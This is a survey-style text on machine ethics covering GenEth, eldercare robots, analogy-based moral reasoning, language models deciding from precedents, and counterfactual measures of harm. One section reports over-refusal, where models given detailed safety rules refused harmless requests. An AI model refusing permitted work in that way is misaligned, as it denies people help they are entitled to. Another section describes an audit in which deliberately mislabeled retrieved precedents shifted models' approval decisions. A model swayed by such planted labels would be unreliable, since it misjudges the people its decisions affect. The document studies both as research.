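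In the next case, a driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist judges that the car should take over. The differences are (0, 2, −2), which the existing clause does not cover. GenEth tightens that clause and adds another, "staying in lane ≥ 1". After six cases, the rule has five clauses. Together they mean roughly that the car should keep to its lane, avoid collisions and injuries, and prevent speeding unless the driver may be speeding to save a life.

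If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist must then change a verdict, name a feature that separates the cases, or use a wider scale.

The same procedure can be tried on Hal, using the two paradigms from casuistry as agreed cases.

| Agreed case | Verdict | Saving the person in need | Owner's safety | Owner's property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
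| Hiker breaks into the cabin | Take | +4 | 0 | −2 |
| Patient could take a neighbour's only dose, and the neighbour would die | Leave | −4 | +4 | +2 |

Raising the bounds only as far as necessary gives a rule with two clauses, "need ≥ −3 and safety ≥ −3" or "safety ≥ 1". If Carla has plenty of insulin, Hal's scores equal the hiker's and he may take some. In the original story, someone might score the 0.25 chance of Carla's death as a less serious violation. Subtracting the scores for leaving the insulin from those for taking it then gives (+4, −2, −2), which satisfies the first clause. The reverse subtraction gives (−4, +2, +2), which satisfies the second, so the rule makes each choice preferable to the other.

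Another case, with a moderate danger to the owner, would remove the conflict if ethicists could agree on it. Anderson and Anderson would not let a machine decide where ethicists disagree, but they note that GenEth can at least show whether the disagreement is about which features matter, how strongly each is present, or how much each counts.

### Agreement with ethicists as a test

To evaluate GenEth's rules, Anderson and Anderson devised an Ethical Turing Test, which a system passes if enough of its answers match those of ethicists. Five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project, each answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60% of the questions repeated GenEth's training cases, and the rest were new. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of the 140 answers, or about 88%.

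The project's own ethicist agreed with the system on all 28 questions. The other four agreed on 25, 25, 24 and 21, or about 85% overall (95 of 112). All five agreed with the system on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11. They disagreed most about refused treatment, the dilemma for which the Andersons had built MedEthEx.

The useful evidence comes from the four outside ethicists, whose answers suggest that the rules capture more than a single philosopher's opinions. A stricter test would have used only new cases, since GenEth's rules fit their training cases by design. Anderson and Anderson expected that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would raise agreement. It probably would, but it would also point the ethicists to those features, and noticing them is a large part of the judgement being tested.

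Ethicists could all agree and still be wrong. Anderson and colleagues describe respect for autonomy as part of a recent shift in medicine away from paternalism. A program trained on cases that an earlier generation agreed on might have learned to keep pressing the religious patient, and experts of that generation might have approved it. Agreement is more useful as a minimum standard. If most ethicists reject a rule's verdicts on easy cases, its designers have good reason not to put it in a robot.

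### A robot that ranks its actions

With Vincent Berenz, the Andersons put such a rule in a Nao, a small humanoid robot they programmed to help care for elderly people. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) describes how the Nao chooses what to do. The robot registers facts such as a low battery, the time for a medication reminder, or a patient who has not moved for a long while. It uses these facts to score six actions on seven duties, and the rule picks the preferable action. The table shows one moment when reminding the patient is preferable. It omits three duties on which every action scored zero.

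| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for use | Do good to the patient | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge battery | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Remind** | **+1** | **−1** | **−1** | **0** |
| Engage the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify an overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Reminding is the only action that keeps a commitment. Charging would leave the robot more ready, and looking for a task would do the patient more good, but the rule ranks both below reminding.

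Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, imagine a day in the life of a more capable robot called ETHEL. A resident who is busy talking puts off taking a medicine that would make him more comfortable, and ETHEL accepts the delay. Later he ignores a second reminder, and by then his doctor expects him to be in much pain soon without the medicine. ETHEL explains the problem to him, gets no answer and tells a nurse. ETHEL uses its rule to choose every significant action, including when to recharge, whereas some designs use ethics only to veto actions.

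*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) covers both a simulated and a physical version. Running the rule on a real machine shows that a robot can choose this way. The quality of its choices depends heavily on how accurately it converts sensor readings into scores. If a robot mistakes a frightened silence for a calm refusal, it will apply a sound rule to the wrong numbers.

### Storing examples or storing generalisations

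Once a machine has a general rule, it could discard the cases it came from. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues at Northwestern University compared storing cases with storing general rules, using MoralDM, a program that models how ordinary people make moral decisions. In *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (2008), they counted an answer as correct if it matched the choice of most participants in earlier psychology experiments.

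In one scenario, sending a food convoy to a different refugee camp would save 1,000 people but cause 100 deaths at the first camp. Participants tended not to divert the convoy. MoralDM has one module that applies written rules about "sacred values", which people refuse to trade away, and another that looks for analogies with solved cases. If the modules produce different answers, MoralDM uses the one from the written rules.

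The program gave the correct answer in all 8 scenarios of one experiment and in 11 of 12 in another. In the set of 12, the written rules alone gave the correct answer in 8 scenarios and the analogies in 11. The program had no rule marking land as sacred to Israelis, but it correctly answered a scenario about Israeli settlements by comparing it to a similar case about a nature reserve. A third experiment tested the analogies alone with every possible library of one to seven solved cases. Correct answers became more common as the library grew, but wrong answers did not become less common.

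This version compared each new case with every stored one, which would be impractical with a large memory. In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, Blass and Forbus (2015) tried a faster search that looks for a few similar cases. They chose eight scenarios that are easy to confuse. In one, a bomb is about to kill nine people in a restaurant, and someone could throw it onto the patio, where it would kill one person. In a matching scenario, someone could throw a person onto the bomb. Most people accept throwing the bomb but not the person, although the two scenarios share nearly all their details.

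The fast search ran on stored cases, on generalisations, or on both. The program forms a generalisation by merging similar cases and recording how often each fact occurs in them. When making comparisons, it ignores rare facts, such as the presence of a bomb or a trolley, and uses the structure the cases share. With generalisations alone, the fast search did exactly as well as comparing every case, and it was always correct with seven training cases.

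Stored cases alone did nearly as well with a library of four, but Blass and Forbus report that accuracy fell to 75% with seven. The search returned at most three cases and could be repeated only once, so misleadingly similar cases could keep it from finding the useful one. They expected accuracy to rise steadily with much larger libraries.

Blass and Forbus call their results preliminary, and the design favoured success in two ways. A consistency check prevented the program from giving a wrong answer, though it could still give none. Each stored case also stated why its verdict was right, so the program did not have to work out which facts were morally important. The experiment does support a narrower claim about memory, that generalising removes details that mislead a search.

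### Can a feature change sides?

Ignoring rare details is safe only if they don't matter, and particularists think almost any detail might matter. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), the particularist Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count for nothing, or against the act, in another. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to the friend, but it may be no reason at all if the friend stole the book from a library. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse.

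GenEth cannot represent such reversals directly. It assigns each feature a duty to either minimise or maximise it, and its clauses contain only lower bounds, so a better score on any duty can never make an action less preferable. If "gives someone pleasure" were a feature to maximise, the torturer's enjoyment would count in favour of torture.

Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, reply that these examples describe the feature too crudely. In their view, innocent pleasure always counts in favour of an act, and so does returning property to its rightful owner. GenEth handles contradictions in much the same way, by requesting a new feature. In the driving example, the ethicist judged that the car should not stop someone speeding to a hospital. GenEth still counted the speeding against the driver, but added a duty to prevent imminent harm, which outweighed the speeding.

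A particularist will answer that nobody can know when the list of features is complete. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued further for generalism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn from a limited number of examples how to apply words like "right" to new cases, they argued, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so if right acts had no pattern in common. This argument seems strong, but GenEth also requires a pattern that can be stated in a few clauses, and a pattern that people can learn to recognise may be too complicated for that.

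The dispute matters most for machines with a wide range of tasks. In MedEthEx's one dilemma, it is hard to think of a patient for whom preventable harm would be a reason to accept a refusal, so fixed directions are probably safe. A household robot would meet far more combinations of features. If Dancy is right, its rule could pass every test on agreed cases and then fail in a new case where a familiar feature counts in the opposite direction. Even if the generalists are right that a sound rule exists, ethicists might need very many cases to find it.

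Suitable cases are hard to find. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* contrasts ethics with cancer detection, where pathologists can label each image as healthy or abnormal. Ethical situations rarely have an objectively correct label, so this later medical project looked to cases from clinical ethics committees. Hospitals tend to send these committees their difficult cases, whereas the Andersons chose cases with a settled answer.

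Dyoub, Lisi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards practical ethics for AI*, review about two decades of machine ethics and propose a modular framework for deriving practical rules from experience. They suggest that norms could emerge from reasoning about particular situations in each domain and change over time, and they give medical case studies as examples. Rules could then improve after deployment, provided that someone keeps judging the new cases. Guido Boella's talk in SIPEIA's *Book of Abstracts* (2026) moves away from explicit rules and towards deep learning as a source of tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot put into words.

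## Giving past decisions to language models

HYPO, SIROCCO and GenEth could use only cases that a person had already turned into dimensions, coded events or scores. A language model can read the stories of Hal and the hiker as written, then write a verdict with reasons. Designers can include past decisions in the prompt, the text the model receives each time it decides, or train the model on them beforehand.

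### Reading cases without codes

*Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to replace most of the hand coding. A person lists factors only for the new case, and the past cases stay in ordinary prose. For each past case, a model checks whether the list covers everything in it. If so, the past case is relevant, and the model picks out the factors that case contains. A formal procedure then works out the verdict.

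They tested the system on invented credit-card applications with ten possible factors, such as stable employment or missed payments. When the new application had all ten, the system's verdict matched that of the formal procedure working from correct factors in at least 96% of tests. When it had six, agreement fell to between 24% and 46%. Putting all the cases in one prompt and asking for the outcome did better, at 42% to 76%.

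The models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, too often classified irrelevant past cases as relevant. This mistake cannot occur when the new application has ten factors, because every past case is then relevant, but when it has six, only about one in sixteen is. Even when a case was relevant, the models extracted the factors correctly only about 80% of the time. Using language models saves people from coding the cases, but it also leaves the models to judge relevance, which people used to do as part of the coding.

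### Letting precedents vote

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) compared decisions based on precedents with decisions based on written rules. In the precedent-based method, a search finds the 15 past cases whose embeddings are closest to that of the new case. A person or a language model then marks each one as a precedent or as not applicable. The most common decision among the chosen precedents becomes the verdict, and the closest precedent breaks any tie. The model receives one past case at a time and classifies only its relevance, so it never judges the new case directly.

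One task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments in three communities on the discussion site Reddit, and the correct answer was whatever the moderators had done. The other was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, and the correct answer was the average rating given by a particular group of people. The human judges were 35 Reddit users and 60 people from a paid survey site, and the language model was a version of GPT-4. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate judgements were with precedents than with rules.

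| Whose decisions the judge had to match | Gain for people | Gain for the model |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games (video games) | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole (personal conflicts) | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| People who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| People who had been targets of toxic posts | 19.1 | 20.8 |

Some of these samples were small. The human result for r/Coronavirus comes from a single batch of ten comments.

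The human judges also gave their own verdicts after reading the precedents, which they were free to ignore. In the four groups where voting had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly better than verdicts under the rules, so the benefit came from making the precedents binding. But on r/AmItheAsshole, free verdicts were 20 points better than verdicts under the rules. Chen and Zhang suspect that binding precedents helped less there because the moderators are lenient towards doubtful comments.

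Accuracy here means agreement with what a group has already decided. A file of the group's past decisions has a natural advantage over rules on this measure, because it reflects habits that nobody wrote down as rules. A moderator needs this kind of agreement, but in Hal's case the same method would only predict what his community would say about taking the insulin.

### Building a file of cases

Moderators leave records of thousands of decisions, but few comparable records exist for the questions people ask AI systems. *Case Repositories*, by Feng, Chen and colleagues, proposes a way to create such records, starting with real questions from online forums. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what legal strategy to follow.

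In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of answer an AI system could properly give to such questions, from a refusal to specific advice with facts. They also explained what their answers depended on, which for the game company included whether children play the games, where the company operates and whether its advertisers collect data too. A language model then rewrites the question by changing one of these factors. In one version the advertisers collect nothing, in another they collect data separately, and in a third they share it with the company. Under the plan, members of the public would judge the possible answers and improve unclear cases.

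HYPO's designers also wanted to vary cases along a dimension, and a language model makes this easy. If experts named the danger to Carla as a dimension, the model could write versions in which she has a month's supply, a day's supply or a single dose. Public verdicts on these versions would then show where opinion changes. The file would still cover only the dimensions the experts had thought of.

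### Training a model on cases

A repository stays outside the model, so a designer can move it from one model to another, whereas training changes the model itself. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, for example, trains a model to reason through detailed safety rules before it answers. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) suspected that long rules lead models to react to words rather than situations. A model might refuse to help someone "eliminate" jobs at a company because the word sounds violent.

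They first compared two prompts without any training, one with detailed safety rules and the other with a few general rules and some illustrative cases. The table shows how often three models complied with harmful requests.

| Model | Neither prompt | Detailed rules | General rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.64% | 2.56% | 0.32% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.28% | 0.64% | 0.00% |
| Deepthought 8B | 6.22% | 1.61% | 0.32% |

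The detailed rules also made all three models less helpful with harmless requests.

After Jin and colleagues trained the two smaller models to imitate reasoning from detailed rules, the models still complied with 1.79% and 2.88% of the harmful requests. When they were trained to imitate reasoning from general rules and cases instead, both complied with 0.28%. But this training also reduced the share of harmless requests they answered, from 88.0% to 85.2% for Llama and from 88.8% to 86.6% for Deepthought.

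The final method, case-augmented deliberative alignment, trained models with rewards instead of imitation. A model lost a point for complying with a harmful request, got nothing for a bare refusal and gained one for a refusal with reasons. Compliance with harmful requests fell to 0.2% in both models, and the share of harmless requests they answered rose to 89.1% and 91.2%.

Jin and colleagues also trained the models to prefer reasoned answers to bare refusals, which raised the share of harmless requests they answered to 88.8% and 90.8%. Imitation training on the same kind of cases had lowered that share, so the effect on harmless requests depended on the training method. The comparison with detailed rules is hard to interpret because the case prompt had shorter rules as well as examples, and either change could have helped. Refusal was also the right answer to every request in the reward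 training, which makes those cases easier to learn from than Hal's, in which both people have a serious claim.

### Changing the decisions and the facts separately

A past case contains facts and a recorded decision, and a model might respond to either. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects by changing only the facts or only the decision. They paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund policy, Apple's warranty and the US tax authority's rules for waiving penalties. They wrote 310 requests and kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied.

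In one refund request, a guest on a five-night stay finds that the hot water runs out after about ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that do not work but excludes minor inconveniences. Without precedents, DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six attempts.

For each request, Yao and colleagues wrote three similar cases that the policy clearly rejects and three that it clearly accepts. The rejected cases here were a shower head that sprays slightly sideways, guests who used up the hot water by leaving the tap on, and a complaint made three weeks after checkout. The accepted cases were a host who cancelled the day before, a winter stay with no hot water throughout, and a stay with no running water.

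DeepSeek refused the ten-minute guest all six times when the weak cases were labelled DENY, and approved the guest all six times when the same cases were labelled APPROVE. The table gives its approval rates over all 65 requests. Without any precedents, the rate was 51.5%.

| Label on the three precedents | Strong cases | Weak cases |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| No label | 34.6% | 58.5% |
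| DENY | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the labels from DENY to APPROVE raised approvals by 33.6 points with strong cases and 44.6 with weak ones, an average of 39.1. Some of this resembles sound *a fortiori* reasoning from weaker claims to stronger ones. But the prompt told the model to apply the written criteria, and the labels were sometimes deliberately wrong. Warning the model that past decisions might contain mistakes reduced the effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points, while telling it not to rely on them at all reduced it only to 29.1.

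The unlabelled cases had the opposite effect. After reading about the three weak complaints, DeepSeek approved the request from the guest with ten minutes of hot water every time, calling the hot water an amenity that did not work. After reading about the three strong complaints, it refused every time and called the problem a minor inconvenience. Having ten minutes of hot water seems more serious when compared with a slightly crooked shower head than with a flat that has no water.

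Yao and colleagues repeated the test on three Claude models from Anthropic and three GPT models from OpenAI. They also wrote a second set of precedents, which changed only the details that made each request a close call. The next table lists each effect under both sets, with the original precedents first. The label effect is the change in approvals when the labels change from DENY to APPROVE. The facts effect is the change when unlabelled strong cases replace unlabelled weak ones. Both effects are in percentage points, and parentheses mark results too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

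| Model | Label effect | Facts effect |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1, +51.9 | −23.8, (−12.1) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | +28.2, +31.3 | −22.1, −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (middle) | +11.0, +23.1 | −27.2, −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (large) | (−4.4), (−3.6) | −19.0, −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna (small) | +23.3, +36.4 | −19.5, −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (middle) | (+3.8), (+2.3) | −12.8, −25.1 |
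| GPT-6.1 Sol (large) | (−3.1), −7.9 | −27.2, −41.0 |

The largest models did not follow the labels, but when the precedents differed only in the decisive details, the facts influenced these models at least as much as they influenced the smaller ones. Labels can also have opposite effects on different requests that average out to near zero. With these closer precedents, APPROVE labels made Opus approve 11 requests more often and 20 less often.

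The contrast might be reasonable, because a model could learn from the strong cases what a serious complaint looks like and identify what the new one lacks. But the strong cases might instead raise its threshold for approval, regardless of what the policy requires. To help decide between these explanations, three people judged 40 of the requests. The contrast in DeepSeek was equally large whether they thought a request should be approved or denied, which is consistent with both explanations.

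The results for Sol look more like a bias. It agreed with the human judges in 94.9% of decisions without precedents, and less often with every set of unlabelled cases. Agreement fell even when a keyword search supplied past cases with correct decisions, by 15.4 points for Sol and 19.7 for Opus.

Reversing the label on every past decision in the file shifted DeepSeek's approvals by 24.9 points towards the wrong labels, or by 15.6 points when the search could not find cases written for the same request. The labels had more effect when the precedents closely resembled the case being judged. For precedents written for another request under the same policy, the label effect was only 6.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

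### From refunds to moral verdicts

Refund decisions are a useful test because a written policy gives the clear cases a correct answer, so researchers can tell when a precedent has the wrong label. The close calls also resemble moral problems. In 35 of the 40 requests that people judged, the policy did not directly settle the answer, and people had to decide how serious the complaint was. A model that judges seriousness by contrast with nearby cases could do the same with moral claims. Hal might look more blameworthy next to the hiker, who endangered nobody, than he would alone.

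The audit cannot show that this would happen, or how large the effect would be. Models' verdicts may be more stable on risking a neighbour's life than on hot water, and Yao and colleagues deliberately chose requests on which DeepSeek's answers varied. There is also no moral equivalent of a refund policy that everyone accepts, so if a precedent changed a model's verdict on Hal, researchers would have no agreed answer for judging whether the change was an improvement.

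### The same dilemma in different words

The refund requests were all short fact sheets in one format, whereas people describe moral problems in their own words. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested how much a model's judgement depends on how a problem is told. They had one model rewrite 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole and asked four others, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, who was at fault.

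Trivial edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is about how often the models gave conflicting verdicts on an unchanged post. Changing the point of view altered 24.3%. Retelling the story in the third person, as something that had happened to "the main person", had the largest effect.

The format of the prompt mattered about as much. Requiring the models to explain themselves before giving a verdict instead of afterwards changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts. Moving the same instructions to the system message, which is reserved for a developer's directions, changed 22.5%. Models designed to reason at length before answering were also sensitive to such changes.

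One post came from a man whose girlfriend gets severe anxiety from caffeine. When she asked him for a cup of Earl Grey, he asked whether she was sure, which upset her. Three of the four models blamed nobody. The researchers replaced his closing question, whether he was in the wrong, with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong. Three of the four models then blamed him.

Some of these changes may be defensible. A man who insists on his innocence gives a little evidence about his attitude, and a reader may trust a neutral narrator more than someone telling their own side. A verdict that changes because the instructions appear in a different place is harder to defend.

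Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put a short, morally irrelevant text before each moral problem, about something like a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They took the idea from psychology experiments in which, for instance, a pleasant smell made shoppers more helpful. In dilemmas where both options broke a moral rule, these texts changed the probability of a model choosing an option by 10 to 21 percentage points on average.

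The effect was sometimes large even when one option was clearly right. Unpleasant texts lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose that option by about 30 percentage points. Much of this drop came from adding any text at all, since unpleasant texts lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details did not reliably help, and the effect grew in two of them. Most of the models were very small, and GPT-4.1 was less sensitive than the others. All the models in both studies are older than those in the refund audit, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

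Neither study asked a model to compare two cases, but to compare them a model must still read each story, as it did in the studies. If the hiker's case is on file as a plea in his own words, and a neighbour reports Hal's in the third person, a model might judge the cases less alike than if both men had told their own stories. The error could then spread to other cases, because a verdict that depended on one person's phrasing would become a precedent.

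Chen and Zhang's voting method would cancel some random mistakes about relevance, but not a consistent bias towards one kind of narrator. Designers could reword each case several times and check whether the model selects the same precedents. They could also rewrite every case in one neutral format. This would remove differences in wording, but someone would have to decide which details to keep, and the refund audit found strong contrast effects even between uniform fact sheets.

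### Combining rules with cases

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that designers need to give a model both cases and principles, for reasons that legal theorists have debated for decades. Judges and language models both extend patterns from the past to new situations, and both need a way to choose when those patterns allow several answers.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trains a model on written principles. But if one of the principles is "be fair", the model has to get the meaning of "fair" from the text it was trained on, and it is hard to predict how it will apply the word to a new situation. Decided cases would make the word's meaning more definite.

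Cases have the opposite weakness, which is that they don't settle which similarities between them are relevant. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who defends reasoning by analogy, concedes that it needs standards of relevance from elsewhere, but he trusts judgements about particular cases more than grand theories. Ronald Dworkin held instead that judges should read precedents in light of the principles that best justify them. Caputo concludes that analogies get their structure from principles, which in turn get their meaning from cases.

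Members of the public would choose principles for an AI system and then decide sample cases to show what they mean by those principles. Sometimes people with different principles would agree on a case, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. For instance, one person might put life before property and another might care mainly that owners get compensation, but both could let Hal take insulin that Carla can spare, provided he replaces it. Their shared verdict could then guide the model without anyone settling the disagreement about principles.

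The proposal explains how people could agree on precedents, but it depends on a model learning from them what people intended. DeepSeek approved 51.5% of the refund requests without precedents and only 40.0% after seeing three clear approvals. Researchers therefore need to test in each model whether examples make a principle more predictable, and Caputo also calls for experiments.

### Whose decisions become precedents

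Each project lets a different group set precedents. Chen and Zhang used a separate file for each community, so people who had been targets of toxic posts could apply their own standard. This works when a decision mainly affects the group that made it. But Hal's case also affects Carla, and a file compiled by people who have run out of insulin might differ from one compiled by people who keep a supply at home.

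Feng and colleagues let experts choose the dimensions and the public decide the verdicts. Caputo would rather let the relevant similarities emerge as people discuss many varied cases written by a model. That would reduce the experts' influence, but the model's choice of variations would help determine which similarities people noticed.

Counting verdicts also favours the majority. Anthropic asked about a thousand people to help write principles for a model. The principles that most participants supported would govern the model's answers to everyone, including people who had rejected them. Case files have the same problem if the model always follows the most common verdict.

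As a remedy, Caputo borrows a higher principle from Dworkin, that the model should respect majority opinion except when basic rights are at stake. This principle cannot come from the majority's past decisions, because it is meant to limit them. Someone would have to adopt it separately and then decide whether Carla's claim to her own insulin is a basic right.

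## Harm measured against what would have happened

According to the most widely accepted philosophical account of harm, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. A machine that applies this account has to work out an outcome that never happened, such as how Carla would have fared if Hal had stayed at home. A file of past cases can show how people judged similar conduct, but not what that outcome would have been.

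### Computing a counterfactual

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each observable variable. Each equation calculates its variable from the variables that directly cause it and from unobserved background factors. The model also assigns a probability to every state of those background factors. Once their state is fixed, the equations determine everything else.

An example from Richens, Beard and Thompson's *Counterfactual harm* (2022) concerns a disease that kills half of the patients who go untreated. There are two possible treatments. Half of all patients are robust enough to recover unaided, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% have a fatal allergy to treatment 2. These three background factors are independent of each other, and they determine who recovers:

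- without treatment, patients who are robust
- with treatment 1, patients who are robust or not resistant
- with treatment 2, patients who are not allergic

Suppose a patient received treatment 2 and died. Finding out whether she would have lived without it takes three steps.

1. Update on the facts. Her death shows that she was allergic. It reveals nothing about whether she was robust, so the probability of that remains 0.5.
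2. Change the action. Set her treatment to "none" and leave her background factors as they were.
3. Predict. Untreated patients live if they are robust, so she would have lived with probability 0.5.

The answer is different for a patient who died after treatment 1. He must have been resistant and not robust, so he would have died without treatment too. The survival rate of untreated patients would not show this, because it does not take into account what his death shows about him.

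### From counterfactuals to a measure of harm

Richens and colleagues compare what happened with what a default action would have brought. For a medicine, the default might be a placebo. If *a* is the action taken, *y* the outcome and *d* the default action, the counterfactual harm is

h = Σ P(Y(d) = y* | a, y) × max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}.

Here Y(d) is the outcome under the default, y* runs over its possible values, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. For each outcome that the default might have brought, the formula multiplies how much better it would have been than the actual outcome by its probability, given what actually happened. It then adds up the results, leaving out outcomes that would have been worse. If life counts as 1 and death as 0, the harm to the patient who died after treatment 2 is 0.5.

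Before anyone is treated, the expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes. The table shows what happens to 100 typical patients.

| Result | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover, and would have recovered untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

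Both treatments have a recovery rate of 80%, so a machine that maximises recoveries would rank them equally. The expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. But treatment 2 also saves more people who would otherwise have died, and this extra benefit exactly cancels its extra harm.

To make a machine prefer treatment 1, Richens and colleagues replace utility with

V = U − λh,

where λ is the machine's harm aversion. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. In general, the machine will cause one unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ units of benefit.

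Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return her $80, or make a clever trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have earned. An assistant that penalises variable returns shrinks or cancels the investment and never makes the trade, because it treats market swings as if it had caused them. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant makes the trade, which leaves Alice better off however the market moves.

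*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar measure to systems that act repeatedly. It takes the action with the better average outcome and defines its harm rate as the share of people who do worse under it than they would have under the alternative. If effects vary widely from person to person, this share can be large even though the average improves.

### Why outcome statistics are not enough

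Richens and colleagues prove that no fixed scoring that leaves out counterfactuals is safe under all conditions. This holds even if a machine learns from doctors' ratings of its decisions to count a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1.

"Counterfactual Harm" calls an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and causes less expected harm. The paper proves that, for any objective calculated only from the action, the circumstances and the outcome, some change in conditions will make a strictly harmful action score best, even if the machine retrains after the change. The proof assumes that the machine can choose between a default action and at least two others, and that the best result of each action is better than the worst result of any other.

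The proof uses two sets of conditions in which every action has the same success rate. The first treatment kills more patients who would have lived without it in one set, and the second treatment does in the other. An objective based on outcomes scores the treatments the same way in both sets, so in one of them it must favour or at least permit the more harmful treatment.

The theorem shows that such conditions exist, but not that a machine is likely to encounter them. It also raises a difficulty for the harm-averse machine, which could not use outcomes to tell the two sets of conditions apart either. It chooses correctly only because Richens and colleagues assume that it has the right structural causal model.

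They also applied their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model that other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. The default was no drug, so the drug harmed a patient if their symptoms were worse than they would have been without it. Maximising the average improvement gave a dose of 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose could halve the expected harm with a 0.2% loss of effectiveness, or cut it by 90% with a 2% loss.

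These are calculations, not results from patients who took the lower doses. They depend on how the model links a patient's response at one dose to that patient's response at another, and a trial that gives each patient only one dose cannot test that link.

### What data cannot tell Hal

The same definition applies to the Lost Insulin, with waiting as Hal's default action and each life counting as 1. Carla is safe if Hal waits, but if he takes her insulin, she dies with probability 0.25. The expected harm to her is therefore 0.25.

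Hal might also harm himself, by taking the insulin and dying when he would have lived by waiting. In the story, he has a 0.25 chance of dying if he takes it and a 0.16 chance of living if he waits. These figures do not determine the probability that he would die if he took it and live if he waited. If that probability is *q*, the possibilities are as follows.

| | Would live by waiting | Would die by waiting | Total |
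|---|---|---|---|
| Would live by taking | 0.16 − q | 0.59 + q | 0.75 |
| Would die by taking | q | 0.25 − q | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.16 | 0.84 | 1 |

No probability can be negative, so *q* lies between 0 and 0.16. If *q* is 0, everyone in Hal's position who could survive the wait would also survive taking the insulin, and if it is 0.16, none of them would. If the two outcomes were independent, *q* would be 0.04.

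More data of the same kind would not narrow the range because, as in a drug trial, nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Statisticians call a quantity like *q* unidentifiable. The harm to Carla is identifiable only because her outcome is certain if Hal waits.

The uncertainty remains even after the outcome is known. If Hal takes the insulin and dies, the chance that waiting would have saved him is q/0.25, which could be anything from 0 to 0.64.

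Knowing how insulin works can help to estimate *q*. Someone who could survive two hours with no insulin would probably not die from getting too little of it, so *q* is likely to be close to 0. A structural causal model would have to include this conclusion as an assumption.

The value of *q* can also change what Hal ought to do. On average, 1.50 of the two people survive if he takes the insulin and 1.16 if he waits, a difference of 0.34. If the harms to Hal and Carla are added together, taking it is better when

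0.34 > λ(0.25 + q).

Hal should take the insulin for any λ below 1.36 if *q* is 0, but only for λ below about 0.83 if *q* is 0.16. For a machine with λ = 1, the choice therefore depends on *q*, which no experiment on outcomes could determine.

### The case for ignoring counterfactuals

Some statisticians conclude that counterfactuals have no place in decisions. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023), a doctor compares the recovery rates of similar patients with and without treatment and chooses the option with the higher rate. If 49% recover with treatment and 21% without, the doctor should treat. The doctor does not need to know the probability that treatment harms a patient, which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.21.

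Dawid and Senn were responding to Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who combine trial results with records of what patients choose for themselves. This can narrow the range, occasionally to a single number. In one example, men recover at the rates just given when a trial assigns their treatment. Outside the trial, 70% of men choose treatment and 30% decline it, and 70% of each group recover.

Men who choose treatment and recover therefore make up 49% of all men. The recovery rate when everyone in the trial is treated is also 49%, so men who would decline treatment never recover with it. By the same reasoning, men who would choose treatment never recover without it. So treatment helps 49% of men and harms 21%.

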